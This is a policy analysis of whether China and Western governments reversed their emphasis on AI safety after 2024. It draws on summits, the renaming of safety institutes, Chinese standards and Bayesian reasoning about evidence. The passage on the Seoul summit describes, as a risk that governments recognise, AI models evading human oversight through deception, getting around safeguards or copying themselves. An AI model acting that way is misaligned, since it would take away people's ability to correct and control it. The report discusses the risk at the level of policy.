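# Indicators for judging whether the China–West reversal on AI safety is durable

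## What changed places after 2024, and how to tell whether it lasts

As governments used the term in 2023, AI safety meant keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. American and British officials led the first international meetings on the subject. By mid-2025 the US and UK governments were talking mostly about growth and national security, while China's premier was telling a conference in Shanghai that AI should stay under human control. The reversal is the claim that the two sides really did exchange positions, with China stressing AI safety more after 2024 than before and Western governments stressing it less.

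Arguments for a reversal draw on different evidence. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that the word "safety" never appears in the 2025 AI statement from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, argued that American policymakers justify their haste by wrongly portraying China as indifferent to the risks. Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-registered social enterprise that works on AI safety, and writes as an advocate. A student prize essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), states the claim most plainly. It cites a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, where the White House science policy director, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and China endorsed multilateral oversight, and calls this a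 reversal of the roles of two years earlier. The meeting is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can want the UN in charge of AI for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models.

### From Bletchley to Paris

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, agreed a joint text with the European Union. The British government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration deals mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

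Bletchley also produced the first safety institutes. A safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Torchio (2025) explains in *The Paris Summit* that these institutes inform the people who write the rules but do not strictly regulate. Much of their value lies in pre-release testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available.

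Governments went further at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers two kinds of severe risk: a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, by deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The second is close to what specialists call loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, but The Independent reported that China did not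 sign.

The third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a different purpose, and its French hosts named it the AI Action Summit. Its agenda covered investment, culture, jobs and energy, and it drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley had been capped at 100 people. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) among others, commends the two earlier summits in one sentence but otherwise contains almost nothing on frontier risk, with no mention of thresholds, weapons or loss of control. Some sixty countries and blocs signed it, including China, India and the EU, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

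Many accounts of the reversal begin with those two missing signatures, usually alongside a quotation from the US vice-president, JD Vance, who told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) set his remark beside similar moves in London and Brussels. But the two refusals had different explanations. American delegates reportedly disliked the statement's multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*; Torchio adds that they objected to wording on existential risk and to a role for the UN. The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security, and it denied following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and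 US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. However, an analyst at the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to find anything in the statement for the government to disagree with.

In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet even took the British refusal as good news for safety, suggesting that London might be defending Bletchley's legacy against a summit that had abandoned it. They may have been too hopeful, but nothing in the event itself rules that reading out.

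China's signature, conversely, is weak evidence of concern about frontier AI. In 2024 its government did not join the text that dealt most directly with loss of control, and in 2025 it signed one that barely addressed the subject. The list of Paris signatories is therefore much better evidence of attitudes to multilateral diplomacy than of attitudes to frontier AI.

### New names for the institutes

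On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* puts the new emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excludes work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a British minister still warned of risks "from the models themselves", so loss of control remained part of British policy after the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

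The American change went deeper, at least on paper. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that omits loss of control. It would also assess adversaries' AI systems and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

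Informed people disagreed about what the US AI Safety Institute's new name meant. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argued that it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Which reading is right depends on what the centre went on to test, with what staff and money, and under what powers. In December 2025 the international network that linked the institutes also dropped "safety" from its title.

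### Shanghai, July 2025

The high point of China's side of the reversal was the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting's safety content. Premier Li Qiang, the country's second-ranked official, opened the conference and argued that humanity should always control AI. For the first time, one of the main sessions dealt explicitly with safety. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated research academy, warned there that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On the main stage, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, said that systems that direct their own training could exceed humans' ability to predict and control them. On the sidelines, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling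 for verifiable red lines on how AI systems behave.

A new organization, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), hosted the safety session. It launched around the time of the Paris summit and presents itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. An official of the state planning agency confirmed in Shanghai that it had government support. In early 2025, the Chinese-affairs newsletter Geopolitechs had described it as a loose network that had no secretariat or executive body and was unlikely to test models in the near term.

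Other details make the event look less significant. Li's message closely resembled the one he had given a year earlier. Concordia AI counted 16 smaller forums on safety and governance, out of more than a hundred, compared with 15 in 2024. Concordia AI hosted one of those forums and has an interest in the subject growing, so its finding of no real growth deserves some trust. The conference's main document, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points. The tenth covers safety, including risk assessment, testing and emergency response. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, industrial use and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a global body for AI cooperation, which Chinese officials have since promoted as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its stated aims also put innovation and access ahead of governance.

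Between 2024 and 2025, Chinese officials increased the prominence of AI safety more than the amount of it, while American officials changed their position outright. Most of the gap that observers noticed between China and the West in 2025 seems to come from changes in the US position and, to a lesser degree, the UK's.

### One Chinese word, and three Western actors

Comparison across languages is also difficult because Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In official documents, the word also covers political security, the protection of Communist Party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of AI services. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to guard against 31 risks. Violations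 of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list. Sample questions prepared partly by a body that helped draft the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Ten of the seventeen Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards. Western researchers had praised the pledge as a sign of convergence, but China Media Project concludes that it was probably about political security first. That goes a little far if applied to everything Chinese experts say, since Yu and Zheng in Shanghai were plainly talking about weapons and runaway systems. Still, a Chinese text about *anquan* is evidence for the reversal only where it concerns the dangers named at Bletchley and Seoul. English terms need the same check. A British institute that tests models for help with biological weapons is doing safety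 work whatever it is called, and the G7's zero mentions of "safety" are evidence only of its vocabulary until someone checks what the seven governments do.

"The West" includes at least the US federal government, the EU and the UK, whose AI policies do not move together. Any claim that it has or has not returned to safety should therefore specify which part. The EU signed the Paris summit declaration, but DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports that its leaders also used the summit to announce tens of billions of euros for AI infrastructure, and that President Macron promised simpler rules so that Europe could "resynchronize with the rest of the world". By the summer of 2026 the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. Over the same months, according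 to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the Trump administration set out a voluntary federal approach centred on security and adoption. EU member states also act on their own. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Security Institute, a decision that LawAI (2026) traces to the commitment Germany made in Seoul two years earlier.

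### What it would mean for the reversal to last

Around the time of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, Chinese authorities are said to have given AI safety less weight than a given Western government did, or about the same, and in 2025 to have begun giving it more. Nobody can measure that weight on a single scale. The reversal is durable if Chinese authorities continue to give safety more weight than that government does through changes of leader, shocks and new generations of models. It ends if the Western government raises its concern for safety to China's level, or if Chinese authorities lower theirs to the Western government's level.

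| | China keeps its emphasis on safety | China drops its emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| **Western governments do not return to safety** | The gap persists and the reversal lasts | The gap closes from the Chinese side; neither stresses safety |
| **Western governments return to safety** | The gap closes from the Western side; both stress safety | The old order comes back, with the West ahead |

The reversal survives in only one of the four cells, and the other three differ widely in their consequences. If American policy turned back towards safety while China's held, the reversal would end and the world would look rather like it did at Bletchley, but with more capable models. The reversal would also end if Chinese officials lost interest while American officials stayed uninterested, but then nobody would be attending to frontier risk. Asking whether the reversal has ended is therefore of little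 use without also asking which side moved.

Both sides' positions were shifting in 2026, but the evidence is mixed and needs sorting before it is added up. In May, the Civitas Institute described a "sea change" in the American debate, after a long period in which the administration had seemed firmly in favour of rapid deployment. In August, Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, summarising the *New York Times*, described rising American anxiety after AI systems had hacked into computer networks. In China, by its account, the prevailing view was that AI is manageable, and companies strongly favoured open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. That would narrow the gap from both directions. But in July Xi Jinping spoke in person at the Shanghai conference for the first time, which DigiChina's *Forum* discusses,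 and the September headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and a third version of a national safety framework.

### Sorting evidence by what it costs

Four layers are enough to sort the evidence by what a government gives up to produce it and what that government would lose by going back.

Speeches are the easiest indicator to reverse. Vance in Paris, Li in Shanghai and Kratsios at the Security Council each committed their governments to very little, and a successor, or the same speaker a year later, can easily say something else. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* quotes Kratsios as saying that the United States would "totally reject" international efforts at centralised control, but that statement binds nobody. Speeches do show what leaders want others to believe, and in China a top leader's words guide the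 officials below. But China Media Project found that the economic aims of companies and provincial governments frequently override safety in practice, despite what Xi has said about balancing the two.

Non-binding texts are somewhat harder to issue and to abandon, because officials have to negotiate them and critics can later quote them. They create expectations but carry no legal penalty. The summit declarations are in this category, as is the Shanghai action plan, which was published in the conference's name and designates no body to carry it out. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) labels the Paris statement "NBI", for non-binding instrument.

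The third layer is money and staff. A government that pays people to test models gives up other uses for the money and creates a group of specialists who will object if the work stops. An institute's budget is therefore better evidence of durability than its name, and it matters whether CnAISDA gets its own staff.

The evidence that is hardest to produce is an enforced binding rule, meaning a law, regulation or mandatory standard with a legal penalty for breaking it. Such a rule takes time to pass, imposes costs on companies that can complain, and has to be repealed publicly. This layer includes only enforced rules because a rule can be passed and never applied. A provision in a statute is also not necessarily a binding rule. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI, but much of that article lists things the state will support or improve, including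 research, computing power, ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. Although this is law in form, for a developer deciding what to test it is closer to a statement of policy.

A rule can place heavy demands on companies without being good evidence of concern about AI safety. China requires companies to file their models with the CAC before launch, but much of what this shows is that the authorities care about political content. An observer who looks only at the fourth layer could conclude that China has strict AI safety rules on the basis of tests about political topics such as Taiwan. Speeches alone are also poor evidence, because they could support almost any conclusion about any government.

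### How much one event can show

In this report, an indicator is a dated, publicly observable event or figure that is more likely under one view of the reversal than under another. Even an important, widely reported event is useless as an indicator if it is equally likely under both views.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. In its odds form, for two rival views A and B and an event E:

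odds of A against B after E = odds before E × (probability of E if A is true ÷ probability of E if B is true)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the event should not change our belief, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more our belief should change.

Suppose an observer thinks the reversal is equally likely to last (A) or turn back (B). The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Say there is a 0.4 probability under A, and 0.1 under B, that within two years a Chinese regulator blocks the release of a leading domestic model because tests showed it could help someone build a biological weapon. The ratio is 4, so if this happens, the odds become 4 to 1 and the observer's belief in A rises from 50% to 80%. A speech in which a senior Chinese leader says humans must control AI is much weaker evidence, because Chinese leaders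 give such speeches under nearly any policy. If its probability is 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, the ratio is 1.125, and the speech alone raises belief in A from 50% to about 53%.

| Invented example | Probability if A | Probability if B | Belief in A if it happens | Belief in A if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator blocks a dangerous model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 40% |
| Leader calls for human control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |

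The last column shows how far belief in A should fall if an event doesn't happen. Routine events, such as an expected speech, are informative mainly when they fail to occur. The speech itself would barely change belief in A, but the likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.1:0.2, which lowers belief to 33%. A blocked model would be strong evidence for A, but two years without one should lower belief only to 40%, because it was never very likely under either view.

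If a government defending the Bletchley Declaration would have been about as likely to refuse to sign in Paris as one abandoning it, Britain's refusal has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is almost no evidence of a reversal. The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute is somewhat better evidence, because a government committed to frontier safety would have had little reason to choose the new name. But a government that kept the testing and wanted political cover might have changed the name too.

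Multiplying ratios is valid only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Three such events, each with a ratio of 4, would take even odds to 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%. But if all three follow from one decision, then once the first has happened, the other two will happen whichever view is right. Their ratios, given the first, are therefore about 1, and the total stays at 4 to 1, or 80%.

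Much of the evidence for a Western retreat in 2025 results largely from one election. Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI safety order on 20 January, within hours of taking office. The refusal in Paris followed in February and the renaming of the US institute in June. Together these events show how thoroughly the new administration acted, but they don't provide several separate reasons to expect the policy to last. Li's speech, the action plan and the safety session in Shanghai likewise came out of a single state-backed conference over three days. Signals from actors with different motives, such as a German security council and an American standards agency, are closer to being independent.

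It also helps to choose an indicator before the event. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) called the coming Shanghai conference an "early litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Leaders' engagement went fairly well, as the premier spoke on stage about human control. The evidence on commitments was mixed. An updated set of company commitments was released at CnAISDA's session, with 22 signatories, up from 17. It added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining them, dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots, and remained voluntary. Optimists and sceptics can disagree about whether the test was passed because it didn't specify what would count as a pass.

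## Three views: the reversal will last, it will turn back, or it never happened

Commentators who agree about what governments did in 2025 draw different conclusions. Some of their arguments imply that the reversal will last, because it follows from interests that will remain after the politicians involved leave office. Others imply that it will turn back when a government changes, an AI system does serious damage or China's economy shifts. A third group doubts that the two sides changed places, because most of what Chinese officials regulate as safety has little to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

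These three views are lines of argument more than camps. Most people who wrote about the reversal described it without predicting whether it would last, and the same person's work can support more than one view. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has made points that support all three.

### The case that it will last

The case for a lasting reversal is that Western governments had stronger reasons to retreat from AI safety than who was in office, which a later election could change. Kraus documents the retreat in the most detail, comparing the G7's statements on AI from year to year. In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the members agreed on a code of conduct that asked developers to test advanced models for biological dangers and for the ability to copy themselves. The 2024 texts expressed both hopes and warnings. The ministers' plan for AI in the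 workplace repeatedly mentioned risks, and even a policy paper on AI and tourism included several pages about them. At that year's summit in Apulia, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

In their 2025 statement from Alberta, G7 leaders had two main worries: the strain on power grids and "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". They did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats. Some of this contrast comes from comparing different kinds of document, since a leaders' statement about prosperity will naturally cover danger less than a ministerial plan about working conditions, but the leaders chose prosperity as their subject.

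Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the change to Donald Trump's return to office. The French government changed its position a year before Trump's election. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models, although it had proposed adding such models to the AI Act 18 months earlier. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of its founders, former digital minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Governments elsewhere had similar motives, and none of these depends on who is president of the United States. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, so other countries fear that caution would leave them still further behind.

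The belief in a race with China also predates Trump's second term. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Washington policy circles came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would dominate permanently. In January 2025, reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff came back to China. China Focus adds that the United States now treats frontier AI as a strategic export to promote, and that the economics of policy research in Washington reinforces the split with Beijing.

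On the Chinese side, the most durable motive is the Communist Party's interest in control. In late January 2026, Xi Jinping told officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine but must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The Party once saw the internet as a threat to its existence and brought it under control through censorship and pressure on large companies. It has similar reasons to control AI tightly, whatever Western governments do.

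Chinese officials also have evidence that regulating AI need not make China fall behind. Sheehan argued in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI since 2021, and that its companies largely caught up with American ones over the same period. The rules did hurt companies at first. Some waited months for permission to launch a chatbot, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Sheehan attributes the later success to talent, capital and computing power rather than to regulation, but the experience still weakens the economic argument for dropping the rules.

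China also gains diplomatically from talking about safety. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expected Chinese influence inside international organisations to grow as the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* explains the launch of WAICO, China's proposed global body, similarly: officials in Beijing probably saw a gap left by "America First" policies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese leaders were using the quality of the country's newest models to support a bid to write the rules for AI. A government that wants that role has reason to keep talking about safety.

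Yet none of these writers says outright that the reversal will last. Kraus describes a shift and calls it a gamble, but notes that American states, standards bodies and several safety institutes were still working on risk. Werbach describes a divergence, but suggests that the two countries may be closer than they look. China Focus comes closest, saying that established interests in Washington are reinforcing the gap. The view that the reversal will last is therefore mostly an inference from causes that others identified, and it depends on those causes continuing to push the two sides apart.

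That is doubtful in the case of competition. If a race makes governments play down risk, it should affect China as well as the West. Discussing both countries' 2025 plans, Just Security argues that neither government wants strong safety measures that its rival might ignore. Rivalry alone would lead both governments to neglect frontier AI risk, and the gap would close because China did less.

The two Chinese motives are steadier, but they give officials less reason to work on safety than the argument requires. Political control is a reason to censor chatbots, but no particular reason to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Diplomatic gain requires speeches and institutions, and the speeches often don't have to be about safety. Concordia AI found that discussion at the ministers' meeting during the 2025 Shanghai conference appeared to centre on cooperation among developing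 countries. Risk was on the agenda, but the official summary did not emphasise it.

A better argument for durability is that avoiding accidents is in each country's own interest. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each government to reduce AI risks when it believes its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. China would then stay focused on safety even if its diplomats found a more useful subject. But the same reasoning applies to the United States, so it gives no reason to expect a permanent gap between the two countries.

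### The case that it will turn back

Singer and Matt Sheehan have the most developed theory of why Chinese policy might swing. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that policy depends on how strong Chinese leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, the country's technology to be, and on how well the economy is doing. When leaders feel technologically vulnerable, they treat AI as a source of economic growth and relax the rules, and they reassert political control when they feel strong.

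| Era | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the United States | Growth of around 6.5% a year | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | CAC |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | CAC and the state planning agency |
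| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Back at the frontier | Weak, with venture funding for AI startups down by almost half in a year | Not yet clear |

The Go-Go Era began with a national plan that aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Provinces competed for companies with subsidies and research parks, and China's share of global equity investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Leaders thought China was catching up and that early regulation would slow it down. They also knew AI mainly as narrow tools, such as facial recognition, that helped the state more than they threatened it. Officials started to worry only towards the end of the era that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes could weaken the Party's control of information.

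By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed the country had caught up. The economy's strong rebound from the first pandemic lockdowns made it seem safe to discipline the technology sector. Regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and then for deepfakes. Some provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But the rules created a compulsory register of algorithms, which officials later adapted for chatbots, and regulators learned from them what they could usefully ask of companies.

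The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended this confidence. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a month earlier, the property market was in crisis, and people were protesting against pandemic controls. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In April 2023 the CAC nevertheless published a draft regulation in the old style. It would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could have done. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final version in July was much softer. According to The Star's reprint, the information controls now covered only output that the general public could see.

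China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was the second of seven bodies to sign the final regulation, and the order of signatures in China indicates influence. The government also postponed a general AI law. Singer and Sheehan sum up the period's thinking with the title of an article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

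Then DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released its R1 model in early 2025, and leaders' confidence returned while the economy stayed weak. The signs since then have been mixed. Authorities in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening its investors, some of its staff reportedly gave up their passports, and regulators adopted compulsory labels for AI-generated content. But local governments also rushed to install DeepSeek's models in public services, and national leaders promoted the use of AI throughout industry. Singer and Sheehan think high technological confidence and weak growth now push policy in opposite directions, for the first time since 2017, so they decline to forecast its course. Their model does predict tighter control if growth recovers and looser control if confidence falls.

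Their own account of the Go-Go Era suggests a firmer prediction. The economy was growing steadily then, but leaders thought the technology lagged behind, and policy followed their view of the technology rather than the economy. If confidence in the technology usually matters more than growth, control should tighten now even though growth is weak. Chinese regulation has so far moved in that direction. By July 2026, according to Sheehan, regulators had added strict rules for companion chatbots and were developing safeguards for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions.

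However, three completed eras are weak evidence of a cycle, and nobody can observe leaders' confidence directly. By June 2026 Sheehan thought American companies had regained some of their lead, which on this theory should have made Chinese leaders less confident and led them to loosen the rules. In July the new Chinese model Kimi K3 was on display in Shanghai, which should have made them more confident and led them to tighten the rules. Unless an observer says beforehand what would count as high or low confidence, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

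Some of the swings also have a simpler explanation, which a contributor to DigiChina's forum on China's five-year plan calls "trigger-based regulation". The state lets a new technology spread, then steps in when a danger becomes visible and politically awkward. Self-driving cars fit this pattern well. Regulators slowed approvals after a crash in March 2025 killed three university students in a Xiaomi car that was using assisted driving. Neither national confidence nor growth had much to do with that decision. If triggers matter most, observers will learn more about future policy from a serious accident involving a Chinese AI model than from the growth figures.

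The larger problem with applying Singer and Sheehan's model to the reversal is that it explains political control of technology companies, which has not moved in step with concern about frontier AI. Senior Chinese experts began to warn about catastrophic risks during the Catch-Up Era, when controls were loosening. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* reported in August 2024, five months before DeepSeek's R1, that safety had already risen on Beijing's list of priorities. More control could even hinder safety work. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese companies used to have wide latitude over their frontier safety policies and may now hesitate to depart from unstated Party preferences. Control could therefore tighten without bringing any more safety work on dangerous capabilities, or loosen while that work continued.

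The Western version of the temporary view is simpler. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, written the week of the summit, Peter Wildeford pointed out that prevailing opinion about AI had differed in each of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and predicted that it would be quite different again in 2026. He thought people overcorrect and give recent events too much weight, as many did during the COVID pandemic, when early complacency gave way to forecasts that society would never be the same. Wildeford, a professional forecaster, was one of the few to publicly predict that the change would not last.

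In the United States he was largely right. On his first day, Trump promised to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The main reason was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit security flaws in software. Fortune (2026) called the change a "policy pirouette". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing" when he spoke in Paris, and that a growing number of federal officials now shared the worries he had mocked.

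Public opinion was pushing in the same direction. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reported that only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, that more feared for their jobs, and that many blamed data centres for higher energy bills. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that by July employees at leading American laboratories were asking Washington to help control the pace of the AI race. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections could also bring change.

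But a forecast that the mood will shift again is also a reason to doubt that any return to safety would last. Trump cancelled the first version of an order on testing new models hours before the signing ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a weaker, voluntary version about two weeks later. At the end of June the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". Officials were also worried mainly about hacking and other misuse, and much less about loss of control. These events are good evidence that the American retreat of 2025 was not permanent, but they don't show what will replace it.

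### The case that it never happened

According to the third view, the reversal never happened, and observers wrongly assumed that China and the West shared a concern because both used the word "safety". The China Media Project bases this argument on the CAC's 2025 standards, which list 31 risks and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Developers must update the questions at least monthly and cover every language their service supports. Sheehan explains that to clear the CAC's compulsory filing, a model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of the questions, which cover subjects ranging from inciting people to subvert state power to age discrimination.

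The China Media Project also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied only that the government was working hard to protect the cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some programmes but steered the user towards official ones. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model also answered that there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan. The answers to these few questions show that the compulsory tests shape the models' answers, but not how much other safety work the three companies do.

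California requires developers to plan for the possibility that an AI system could escape human control or cause a large number of deaths, Singer told the New York Times in an article reprinted by The Star. China's rules are heavy, but they concentrate on information and data protection. When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with at least six sets of AI rules, including its duty to stop illegal information from spreading.

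The West has binding law on frontier AI, although the US federal government did not write it. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with stricter duties for the riskiest models, and under the act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The 16-month postponement affects the act's separate rules for high-risk uses. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York also has a law, the RAISE Act, which aligns the state with California, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curb the states' ability to regulate AI, but it cannot repeal state laws. To remove them against the states' wishes, the administration would need Congress or the courts.

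Just Security also questions the reversal, by comparing the two governments' national AI plans from July 2025. The American plan avoids the phrase "AI safety" but covers similar topics under other names, including control, robustness and "novel national security risks". It names dangers that agencies should test for, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and makes CAISI one of the bodies responsible. The Chinese plan calls in general terms for timely risk assessment and tiered management. Both plans put safety second to growth, but the American one was more detailed on frontier AI, even at the supposed height of the reversal.

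Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure whether the three powers mean the same thing by safety. They collected official texts from the EU, the United States and China for the years 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their program moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases along each text and counted which terms appeared in it together. From these counts they calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of each pair of terms:

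NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other. In the Chinese texts, for example, "stability" appears in 135 windows, and 128 of them also contain *anquan*. The published figures imply about 6,200 windows in total, of which 2,294 contain *anquan*, so only about 50 would contain both terms by chance, and the score is 0.24.

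The study also measures each term's influence across the whole network using eigenvector centrality, which is high for a term connected to other influential terms.

| Texts | Terms most closely tied to safety or *anquan* (NPMI) | Most influential term (eigenvector centrality) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Conformity assessment (0.455) |
| United States | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Education (0.437) |
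| China | Stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) | Generated or synthetic content (0.484) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China govern different things under the same name. EU officials certify AI as a product, American officials manage it as an engineered system with risks in each sector, and Chinese officials oversee it as part of the social order. They think this difference is too deep for goodwill and technical adjustment alone to align the three approaches.

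Their figures support a more modest conclusion. A term that occurs once is counted in 15 overlapping windows, and in the American texts "robustness" and "reliability" are each counted in exactly 15, so the finding about what safety means in the United States seems to rest on a single use of each word. The Chinese result has more support, with around nine uses of "stability", but testing is a close second, and a reader could cite this to argue that China takes safety seriously. The authors also point out that policy texts may differ from what officials enforce.

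The study also combines three years of documents into one network for each power. This mixes Biden's order with documents from after Trump revoked it, so the study can't show whether any power's emphasis rose or fell after 2024. It helps answer whether Chinese and Western officials mean the same thing by safety, which is a different question from whether they switched positions.

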